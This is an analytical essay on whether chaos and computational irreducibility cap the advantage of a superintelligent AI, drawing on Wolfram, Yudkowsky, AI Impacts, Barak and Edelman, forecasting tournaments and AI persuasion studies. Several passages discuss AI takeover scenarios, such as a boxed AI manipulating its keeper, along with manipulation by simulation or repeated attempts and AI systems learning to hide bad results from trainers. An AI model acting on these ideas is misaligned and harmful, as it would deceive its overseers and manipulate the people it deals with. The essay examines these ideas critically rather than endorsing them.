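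Other coarse descriptions predict things that people might want to know. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the spaces into pairs and recorded only how many cars each pair held. The resulting rule predicts where the traffic jams will be without tracking individual cars. Rule 184 isn't one of the complex rules, so a better test is a universal automaton with 14 cell states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Albert and Culik left parts of its rule open, and with some choices for those parts, a four-state description correctly predicts three kinds of lasting structure.

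### Do the useful questions have shortcuts?

Wolfram agrees that irreducible systems have predictable features, which he calls "pockets of computational reducibility", and argues that every such system has infinitely many of them. Rule 30 may have no shortcut for its middle column, but it has some of these pockets along its left edge. From step 2 onwards, ignoring the zeros outside the pattern, each row starts with 1, 1, 0. The fourth cell depends on the second, third and fourth cells of the row above, which are 1, 0 and either 0 or 1. Since 100 gives 1 and 101 gives 0, the fourth cell changes at every step. It is 0 at step 2 and therefore at every even step, so we know it will be 0 at step one billion without computing the rows in between.

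Wolfram therefore disagrees with Israeli and Goldenfeld mainly about emphasis. Israeli and Goldenfeld think the interesting physical questions are often coarse and may have simple answers, so irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity. Wolfram thinks science looks so successful at prediction because scientists have concentrated on systems where their methods work, and engineers have built things out of those systems.

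Both are partly right. The infinite number of pockets proves little by itself, because there are infinitely many predictable facts that nobody cares about. But the questions people need answered aren't a random sample of all possible questions. Wolfram observes that humans evolved alongside nature and developed ways to exploit its predictable features. A farmer wants to know whether the soil is wet enough, not where each water molecule will go. We should expect useful questions about familiar systems to have shortcuts more often than arbitrary questions do, but be less confident about new systems.

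Some useful questions do require every detail. The answer to Rivest's puzzle is useless if it is only roughly right, and he designed the puzzle to have no easy pattern. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only by strict standards like this, which require a prediction to be perfectly precise, to hold for every case, or to hold over unlimited time. Scientists usually accept predictions that meet much looser standards.

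### What Wolfram concludes about AI

In a later essay, *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram applies the same limit to AI as to people. This follows from his principle, but it doesn't imply that AI would gain little from being smarter. A more intelligent system could find more pockets of reducibility, and Wolfram thinks there will always be more to find. His 2023 essay ties technological progress to finding them.

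The essay also argues that nobody can guarantee that a powerful AI will "never do anything bad". Its designers might prove that it has particular features, but to rule out all surprises they would have to make it simple enough to predict, and then it couldn't use the full power of computation. This argument doesn't apply to every guarantee. A program that can print only "yes" or "no" will never print anything else, however complicated the calculation behind its answer. But it is much harder to guarantee that nothing bad will follow from the answer, because that also depends on the people who act on it.

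Wolfram is more reassuring about whether a single "apex intelligence" could improve itself until it dominated everything else. He says irreducibility prevents this, because for any achievement one can specify, some possible computational system would do better. For example, however long one program runs before it stops, another runs longer. He expects many AIs to coexist with no single winner, but admits this might not be true in the short term.

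The mathematics doesn't support this reassurance. Even if there is no strongest possible system, one system can still be much stronger than another, just as a million is much larger than ten although there is no largest number. Some possible system could beat the strongest AI, but that doesn't mean anyone has built it. If anything, Wolfram's argument counts against a hard cap on intelligence, since it implies that for many goals there is always a way to do better. It can't hold for every goal, because nothing can improve on perfect play at tic-tac-toe.

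### The debate with Yudkowsky

In November 2024, Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed these questions for over four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the programme's description, Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens human existence because it may develop goals that differ from human values. Wolfram accepted the risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

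A listener's review on LessWrong, *thoughts after the wolfram and yudkowsky discussion*, describes how Wolfram and Yudkowsky eventually reached their main disagreement. Wolfram accepted that training might give an AI goals nobody intended, but asked whether a goal picked at random would usually be deadly for humans, and seemed to think it wouldn't. In the reviewer's account, he compared the range of possible goals to the many shapes of mollusc shells, each of which ends up with some place in its environment. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any goal would be lethal.

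Irreducibility doesn't settle this question. One commenter on the review complained that Wolfram kept returning to the idea even though Yudkowsky's argument may not depend on it. Another listener was more sympathetic in a blog post, New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), and thought the two had worked hard to understand each other. According to the post, Wolfram said that he had long been used to computers being smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter too.

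That comparison leaves out what matters most to Yudkowsky, which is whether the smarter system is steering towards something. The weather may perform computations that no human can follow, but it doesn't change its behaviour to defeat people's plans. The chess program Stockfish does. Nobody can work out all of Stockfish's moves in advance without doing a similar amount of calculation, yet its victory over a human is easy to predict. In Wolfram's terms, the result of the game is a pocket of reducibility. Similarly, a superintelligence's individual actions might be impossible to foresee even if their outcome was easy to predict.

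## Do these limits bind in human affairs?

Much of what an ambitious agent might want depends on what other people buy, how they vote, or whether they hand over a password. Chaos and irreducibility limit such an agent only if people are hard to predict in the way turbulent air is. Heninger and Johnson think people sometimes are, because the brain can behave chaotically.

### Chaos in neurons and brains

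AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence, beginning with single cells. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical behaviour of a squid's giant nerve fibre. Depending on the conditions, the activity in their model settles down, repeats or becomes chaotic. Experiments on real fibres have found much the same behaviour, though some used conditions far from those in a living squid. One nerve cell in the spiny lobster operates so close to the boundary between regular and chaotic firing that it can switch between them.

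Connecting cells can create chaos or remove it. In a group of connected brainstem neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

Some of the clearest experiments involve the senses. When a light flashes slowly, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes per second, it can't finish responding to one flash before the next, and its responses repeat every two flashes. Above 12 they repeat every four flashes, and above 15 they become chaotic. Researchers saw this in both salamander larvae and humans. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically, but it switches to a repeating pattern when the animal detects a smell it has learned. Each learned smell has its own pattern, which seems to be one of the unstable periodic orbits that the Maryland group's method uses.

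The evidence for chaos in whole brains is weaker. Toyoizumi, a neuroscientist interviewed by the Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024), says "it is still a debate". An EEG records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each picking up millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise. During epileptic seizures the chaos is clear, and uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. But a seizure is a simpler pattern than normal brain activity, so this rate may not apply to someone making a decision.

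AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. This treats the time an error takes to double as if it were the prediction horizon. If the copy's initial error were a millionth of the brain's ordinary variation, it would need about 20 doublings to grow as large as that variation. That would take 6 to 10 seconds at the rate seen in seizures and 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the rate seen in the guinea pig cells. So the horizon could be longer or shorter than a second, but either way it is far too short for planning someone's week.

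Heninger and Johnson leave open how much of this chaos reaches behaviour. Computers are designed so that the jostling of atoms almost never flips a bit. If the brain has a similarly stable level somewhere between atoms and actions, random motion below that level averages out. AI Impacts doubts that it has one, because chaos can occur at nearly every scale that researchers have studied. But even if chaos can occur at each scale under some conditions, a disturbance may not be able to pass through every scale in turn. If one can, complete control of a brain would require correcting atom-sized disturbances inside it. Otherwise, most of the uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which someone else might be able to control.

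A brain can also be reliable on average even when its detailed activity is chaotic. Toyoizumi and a colleague built a model network that uses chaotic activity to estimate where an object is. Its neurons fire irregularly, but how often each one fires over time matches the correct probability for each location. In Medical Xpress' *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024), Toyoizumi calls the results nearly optimal "despite the chaos". This is only a model, but it shows how a brain could make predictable decisions even if its neurons are unpredictable.

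Some animals benefit from behaving unpredictably. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* describes a moth whose flight neurons fire more and more erratically as a bat approaches, making its flight hard for the bat to anticipate. People facing an opponent can also gain from being hard to predict.

### Does unpredictability protect people from manipulation?

AI Impacts argues that chaos makes some plans imagined for a superintelligence absurd, because a tiny unknown somewhere in the chain of events would change the outcome. In one such plan, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, which ends with the AI's factories killing everyone.

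The same page extends the argument to ordinary persuasion. A manipulator might simulate a person, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. This method fails if nobody can simulate a particular brain for more than a few seconds. AI Impacts suggests that the best predictions of people may instead come from heuristics, such as imagining oneself in their place, much as forecasters rely on historical averages for weather far in the future. It therefore thinks the ceiling on manipulation may be fairly low. It suggests checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, but had not done so when the page was written.

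Fraudsters, advertisers and politicians influence people by relying on average tendencies, without simulating anyone's brain. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages, and each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fooled. He can't predict which recipients will be fooled, but he can expect about 1,000 victims, with a standard deviation of about 32. If he writes a message that doubles the chance, he can expect about 2,000.

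A manipulator with a single target can't average over a crowd, but can try repeatedly. If each approach had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 60 succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, because the target may grow suspicious or warn others. But a manipulator in conversation can watch each reply and adjust, which is a form of feedback control.

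Influence can also work without a detailed forecast of a person's brain, and it can last much longer than such a forecast would stay accurate. In a study published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that used evidence to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later.

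Chaos gives good protection against plans that need a particular person to do an exact thing at an exact time, months after the planner last contacted them. It gives little protection against a planner who needs only one of many people to give in, or who can keep talking to the same person.

### Barak and Edelman on planning far ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply similar reasoning to companies and governments. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that plans years ahead. But they doubt such an AI would have a decisive advantage over people who use AI for shorter tasks.

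Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if others can judge the result on its own merits, such as a design for a bridge or a program that must pass certain tests. A strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. As the horizon grows, prediction at first takes more skill and more data. Beyond some point, even the best predictor does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They claim only that small differences can have large effects, not that economies meet the full mathematical definition of chaos.

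In chess, a program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a winning answer to every possible reply. An AI chief executive could not briefly explain a plan like this, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think such plans would be much less useful in business than in chess, because the world contains so many surprises.

A simple calculation partly supports the claim that these limits bind in human affairs. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of going as foreseen, the whole plan works only 12 per cent of the time. But raising each step's chance to 95 per cent triples the overall chance to 36 per cent, so a planner who could foresee each step a little better would gain a lot. The argument therefore holds only if the remaining uncertainty is unavoidable, not just hard for humans to reduce. The calculation also assumes a fixed plan, whereas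 a sensible planner would revise it after each step.

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from intelligence tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85. Those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if fast reasoning were the key to leading a large company, executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

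This evidence is weak. In the same data, chief executives' average score rises with firm size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. AI Impacts points out that companies may have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma, so executives need not be the cleverest people available even if cleverness helps. The data also cover only the human range of intelligence. When critics raised this, Barak and Edelman replied that they couldn't rule out a sudden change far above that range but saw no reason to expect one.

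Critics also objected that chaos theory mostly describes systems that stay within fixed bounds, whereas economies grow. Over 50 years, an investor who earns 7 per cent a year multiplies his money by 29, and one who earns 5 per cent multiplies it by 11. Neither has to foresee particular events. Barak and Edelman's side replies that simple rules capture most of the predictable part of such trends, so a cleverer planner adds little. That seems right for investing in an index fund but less convincing for inventing a new industry, where nobody has a simple rule yet.

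They also argue that it will be hard to train AI systems to plan far ahead. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only 0.004 per cent of the time, so on long tasks it will rarely get a reward to learn from. This is a difficulty for one training method, not a limit on intelligence in general, and trainers can reduce it by rewarding progress along the way.

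Barak and Edelman's conclusion about people using short-term AI also assumes that those people can trust it. Some critics fear that if trainers reward good results, AI systems will learn to hide bad ones. If trainers then checked results after longer and longer delays, they might select systems that plan further ahead to deceive them. Barak and Edelman make a reasonable case that superhuman chess is a misleading model for business and politics, but they don't establish that human strategists are near a ceiling.

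### Predicting six outcomes for 4,242 families

Tests of how well anyone can predict people's lives provide more direct evidence. The best known is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and more than a hundred colleagues published in 2020 as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9, which gave 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, including test scores, health, income and relationships.

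The organisers had also collected data when the children were 15 but had not yet released them. They chose six outcomes from that round: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They gave entrants the outcomes for half the families and asked them to predict the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, many using modern machine learning.

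The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, with the formula

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

The score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even these low scores make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because R² is calculated from squared errors. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error, the square root of the average squared error, is only 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3 per cent smaller.

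The organisers compared the entries with a simple statistical model that used only four variables. Three were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was usually the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries beat this model only slightly. The teams' predictions also resembled one another, and the size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method.

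This is good evidence that, with these data, a better choice of existing methods would not have helped much. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Prediction error is the sum of the error a perfect predictor would still make with the same information and the error from not having learned the best rule. The Challenge measured only the total. The teams had about 13,000 variables but only about 2,100 families to learn from, so they could easily have missed complicated patterns that a larger sample would reveal. A superintelligence that already knew a lot about families from other sources might need fewer examples.

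More detailed data might also help. A questionnaire every few years misses a new friend, a good teacher or an accident the month before the final interview. Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out why predictions had failed, and concluded that we should often expect life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Some events that changed the children's lives happened after the teams' last round of data, so no analysis of the earlier answers could have revealed them. A predictor who kept observing the families might have noticed them in time.

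Gathering better data about people is slow. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some knowledge requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies should not let AI developers scale these up quickly. They also examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, used as an input whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

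### How far ahead can experts see?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested 284 political experts over roughly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than chance on tens of thousands of forecasts, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated past trends. In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, he added that their accuracy approached chance on forecasts about five years ahead. He attributes such limits partly to the butterfly effect.

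But most people were far from the limit. In later tournaments, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", amateurs who were unusually accurate year after year. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. Both groups could read the same news, so chaos can't fully explain the ordinary forecasters' poor results.

How fast forecasts lose accuracy also depends on the subject. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues later scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with. Building a bomb takes years and leaves traces, while a border can change after a sudden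 revolution. Five years is therefore not the prediction horizon for all of politics.

Tetlock advises forecasters to concentrate on questions "in the Goldilocks zone of difficulty, where effort pays off the most". Simple rules are enough for easier questions, and for harder ones even complex models do no better than guessing. Barak and Edelman quote this advice as support for their view. It does support the claim that some questions are hopeless, but Tetlock's data come from humans, so they don't establish where the hopeless questions begin for a better forecaster.

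Predicting who will win an election can be harder than predicting the vote shares. A polling expert may be able to predict each candidate's share to within a percentage point, because millions of individual choices largely average out. That is enough to name the winner when one candidate leads by ten points. But in 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the American presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, or about a hundredth of a per cent. Coarse-graining could not have predicted the winner of a race that close, which a confusing ballot paper in a single county was probably enough to decide.

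Financial markets are hard to predict for another reason. If traders discover that a share tends to rise on Mondays, they buy it beforehand, which raises the price earlier and removes the pattern. AI Impacts describes markets as "anti-inductive" for this reason and is sceptical of studies that claim to find chaos in them. The price movements that remain are those the best traders couldn't predict or couldn't exploit cheaply. They reflect the skill of existing traders and are little evidence of what a much better one could find. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the Medallion fund, which trades on statistical patterns, returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, a period when most investors would have said that prices were unpredictable.

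### Have machines overtaken trained forecasters?

In the same 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that these tasks involve a lot of unavoidable error, and that humans are already close to the limit it sets.

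Forecasting benchmarks usually use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so AI models can't have memorised the answers. As of October 2025, superforecasters had a score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101, after adjusting for question difficulty. Extending the trend suggested that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

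AI systems have also improved in forecasting tournaments. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025. An AI was reported in September 2026 to have won one of the cups. A single win could be partly luck, since a tournament has a limited number of questions and many entrants, but the rise from eighth place makes luck alone a less likely explanation.

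Winning still doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because a ranking doesn't show the margin, and they allowed that AI might match trained people. An AI can also gain by updating hundreds of forecasts whenever the news changes, which people find tedious. That advantage is real, but it may come more from constant attention than from deeper insight. The result does count against the view that forecasting requires a kind of judgement that machines lack.

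Nor does it reveal how near the ceiling is. Suppose that, given all the available information, an event has a probability q, and a forecaster says p. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is the unavoidable error, which caps accuracy here as it did for the rain forecast, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. But nobody knows q for a real election, so an average score of 0.08 might be almost entirely unavoidable error, or three-quarters of it might be avoidable.

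If the best humans and the best AI systems levelled off at nearly the same score, that would be some evidence of a ceiling, but not conclusive evidence, because both read the same news and AI systems learn mostly from what humans have written. For a forecaster who could interview every undecided voter, the probability q would also be different for each election, and usually closer to 0 or 1.

### Persuasion beyond the human level

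For persuasion, the evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor is stronger. In June 2026 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Debaters and canvassers are trained people, and a nearly threefold improvement is hard to call slight.

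Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving to charity isn't against the donor's interests. Donors lose money, but many are glad to have given it. Persuading someone to empty a savings account or betray an employer would be a better test of their exact claim, but researchers can't ethically run that experiment with real stakes. The result is harder to reconcile with Barak and Edelman's doubts about social manipulation. They compared manipulating people to persuading a dog to give up a bone, where being much cleverer than the dog doesn't help much. The result fits their broader argument better, because they expected AI to excel at short tasks with quick, measurable results, and a conversation about a donation is such a task.

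Earlier experiments suggest that the advantage comes largely from supplying many relevant facts and claims. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants in Britain and found this approach the most effective. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

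These results fit the reply to Heninger and Johnson. The same approach worked on most people, so the models didn't need to represent each listener's brain in detail. The results also fit AI Impacts' guess that the best persuader would not work by simulating its target. They don't fit its suggestion that the ceiling may be low, at least if "low" means close to what skilled people can do.

Larger models aren't always much more persuasive. In another 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 language models of very different sizes write short political messages, and tested the messages on nearly 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once a model could write coherently and stay on the subject, making it larger made no clear difference. A single message to a stranger may leave little room for skill, whereas in a conversation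 the persuader can answer the listener's objections.

So persuasion by short message may already be near a ceiling, but the best human professionals were clearly not near the ceiling for persuasion by conversation. A system three times as effective as a canvasser could be close to the maximum or at a small fraction of it. To find out, researchers would have to test successively more capable systems on similar audiences and see whether the gains stop. The tests would have to run over months, because a listener who has lost one argument may be harder to persuade the next time.

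## Do limits that bind everyone erase a smarter agent's advantage?

An absolute limit is the best any agent could do at a task, while a relative advantage is how much better one agent does it than another. For example, an AI system can beat professional canvassers at raising money without being close to the best possible persuader. Chaos, NP-hardness and irreducibility all create absolute limits.

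Heninger and Johnson note that limits on a superintelligence would also apply to anything less intelligent, including humans. The size of a superintelligence's advantage over humans would therefore depend on how close humans already are to those limits.

The earlier formula, P = 1 − 1/I, caps performance at 1. An agent with I = 2 scores 0.5, and a rival a hundred times more intelligent scores 0.995. An agent with I = 100 scores 0.99, and a rival a hundred times more intelligent scores 0.9999. The cap is the same in both cases, but the smarter agent's advantage almost disappears when the weaker agent already scores close to it.

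Even a tiny difference in success rate can matter if failures do serious harm. Over 1,000 car journeys, a driver with a 99% chance of finishing each one without a crash will crash about ten times, while a driver with a 99.99% chance will probably not crash at all. Gwern suggests that a small advantage in reaction time could be enough for self-driving cars to push human drivers out of the market, and perhaps eventually lead to human driving being made illegal.

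### Better rules of thumb than ours

Scott Aaronson relies on this distinction when he argues that robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours. In the passage Gwern quotes, he explains that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to every ordinary digital computer, and plausibly to human brains too. He adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

Human mathematics already relies on rules of thumb. Aaronson's *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* calls it "an extremely hit-or-miss business" and credits its successes to evolved heuristics and to mathematical ideas developed over thousands of years.

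None of this shows that better rules of thumb exist for any particular task, but they do exist for Go. According to Gwern, by 2018 adding a human no longer helped the machine.

Humans and machines aren't equally powerful just because both can carry out any computation in principle, though some people infer that they are. Gwern replies that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might come to understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist.

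A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay objected that "not omniscient" and "little headroom" are different claims. He imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, cooperating and running at 100 times human speed. Such an AI still couldn't forecast the weather two months ahead, but it would be far more capable than any existing organisation.

The example assumes that someone could build and power such a system, but it doesn't require any individual mind to be better than a clever human's. Copying alone can be a large advantage. Gwern points out that producing a human Go champion takes selection from millions of children and at least 15 years of training, while anyone who has AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, can copy it to another computer.

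### Would the argument have ruled out humans?

Critics also say that no step in the argument from chaos is specific to machines, so someone in the Stone Age could have used it to conclude that humans would never achieve much. But people have since walked on the Moon and survived winters in Antarctica. They did this by finding regularities, such as the laws of orbital motion, and by building shelters that work in any weather.

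Gwern makes a similar objection to the argument from complexity in a parable about two worms with 302 neurons each. One argues that a worm with 1,000 neurons would gain almost nothing, because finding the best way through a maze gets exponentially harder as the maze grows. A week later, a property developer flattens their compost heap and paves over it, which illustrates that a much smarter agent can still have a large advantage when some problems are exponentially hard for everyone.

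The objection works against anyone who thinks chaos or complexity is enough to rule out powerful agents. It works less well against Heninger and Johnson, who accept that many tasks still leave ample room for improvement. A careful defender can also accept everything humans have achieved and argue that people have already found most of the regularities an agent could exploit, and that what remains is mostly noise.

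The defender needs a claim like this to place the ceiling near the human level, but it is hard to support. Humans are still making discoveries without becoming more intelligent, so the defender must either expect that progress to stop soon or explain why a smarter agent couldn't make the same discoveries much faster. They must also consider agents that avoid chaotic systems or make them more stable.

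François Chollet comes fairly close to the claim when he says that intelligence has an optimum. But in the posts Noahpinion quotes, he concedes that smart individuals haven't quite reached it.

### Have people found most of the regularities?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This suggests that people have already found many of the easy improvements. But the doubling continued, and the estimate doesn't show how hard the remaining improvements would be for a more intelligent researcher.

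Late discoveries are evidence on the other side. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. He says that it had been known since the 1980s, but that people took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. If useful regularities can go unnoticed for decades, there are probably more to find.

But a lack of data also contributed to the delay. Biologists noticed the unusual DNA sequences in the 1980s, but only realised around 2005 that they might belong to an immune system, after finding that parts of them matched the DNA of viruses. Finding those matches required DNA databases, which were still small in the 1980s. A cleverer biologist might have suspected the connection earlier but would still have needed the data to check it.

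The most direct test of whether humans are near the ceiling is whether machines keep improving after they overtake the best humans. In chess, they kept improving long after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaFold and the AI-written satisfiability solvers also found structure that experts' earlier methods had missed. Route planning, by contrast, leaves little room for improvement, because existing software already finds tours at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

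These tasks all give quick or clear feedback, which makes them easier for machines to learn, so they aren't a fair sample of the tasks people care about. They show that people have missed regularities in some fields, but they are much weaker evidence about long-term planning in business or politics.

### When a slightly better answer wins everything

The argument from complexity also assumes that slightly better solutions bring only slightly greater rewards. Gwern thinks this is particularly doubtful where agents compete. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the first prize. He says an extra 1 per cent a year on investments is worth a billionaire's fortune.

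His investment example depends on how much money the investor manages. A gain of one per cent is $100 on $10,000 and $1 billion on $100 billion. A slightly better decision is worth a lot when someone can apply it on a large scale, and software is often easy to apply on that scale.

Gwern also notes that a mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. He doubts that a cat's extra neurons make it proportionally better at catching mice, and thinks that each additional neuron probably added less than the one before. Yet humans, with about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have remade the planet.

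This is good evidence that diminishing returns to brain size can still have enormous consequences. It is less useful for predicting the returns above the human level. By the same count, elephants have 267 billion neurons, about three times as many as humans, though they use many of these to run their large bodies. Humans also owe much of their power to language, hands and the knowledge of earlier generations.

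Gwern argues that differences in ability among humans are small in absolute terms but have large effects on who becomes rich or does leading research. For example, most people can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. But the large effects may partly reflect competition for a limited number of places. If a university admits the top 100 applicants, a tiny difference in ability can decide who gets in, but the university would produce nearly as much good research with the next 100. A small edge can therefore be worth a lot to the agent that has it without adding much to what everyone achieves together.

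### Carlsen against the machine

Small advantages can also accumulate. Gwern illustrates this with Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player in history, and Komodo, probably the best chess program in 2016. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

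E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882 and Komodo's was 3358, a gap of 476 points. This gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. If we treat that as its probability p of winning each game, its chance of winning at least three games out of five is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.998.

Carlsen would win about one game in 17, but only one match in 500.

An expected score differs from a probability of winning because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 0.94 could mean that Komodo wins 94 per cent of games and loses the rest, or that it wins 88 per cent and draws the rest. In the second case, Carlsen can avoid losing the match only by drawing all five games. That would happen about once in 40,000 matches, so counting draws makes the example stronger.

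A much smaller advantage also becomes decisive with enough repetition. Ignoring draws, a player rated 100 points higher would win 64 per cent of games, 75 per cent of five-game matches and about 99.8 per cent of 101-game matches.

The ratings are a weaker part of the example. Programs get theirs mostly by playing other programs, so comparisons with human ratings are only approximate. Elo ratings also measure who beats whom, not how close anyone's moves are to perfect.

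How often the world resembles a chess match matters more. Chess has at most one winner, both sides start with equal forces, and neither can refuse to play. In most of life, people can work together, and the less intelligent side may start with far more money or weapons. Even in chess, Magnus Carlsen would probably be the favourite in a slow game against the engine Komodo if Komodo started without its queen.

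### Do the rewards compound?

Gwern uses the chess match to argue that small rewards can have large long-term consequences. But the match shows the effect of repetition, not compounding. Each game starts afresh, and playing more games makes the better player's victory more certain by averaging out luck. Rewards compound only if an agent can use what it has gained to gain more.

Compounding can be slow. Suppose two companies start at the same size and reinvest everything, and one grows by 5 per cent a year while the other grows by 6 per cent. The faster one takes about 73 years to become twice as large as its rival, and by then the rival could have copied its methods or hired away its staff. If they grew by 5 and 6 per cent a month, the same lead would take about six years. The premise that rewards don't compound is false in general, but how much they compound depends on how quickly an agent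 can reinvest and how easily others can catch up.

Some outcomes also depend on several abilities at once. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output might depend on motivation multiplied by intelligence and creativity. If the result is the product of five factors, raising all five by 10 per cent increases it by 61 per cent, while raising intelligence alone by 10 per cent increases it by only 10 per cent. An AI gets the larger benefit only if it is better at most of what the work requires.

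### Where the advantage disappears

Luck can outweigh an advantage in intelligence. Suppose an agent wins even-money bets 51 per cent of the time. On a single bet, it is barely better off than someone guessing at random. Over 10,000 independent bets, it has about a 98 per cent chance of winning more than half. A trading firm can make that many bets, but a government deciding whether to start a war can't.

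An advantage can also disappear when all the competitors are very good. When the strongest chess programs play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game ends in a draw. One program may still be much better at analysing positions, but this affects few results. Organisers of computer tournaments therefore choose unbalanced openings to give one side a chance of winning.

Often, though, something other than thinking sets the limit. Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He notes that the commentators Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias have raised the second as a serious concern, though he doubts they fully believe it. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon.

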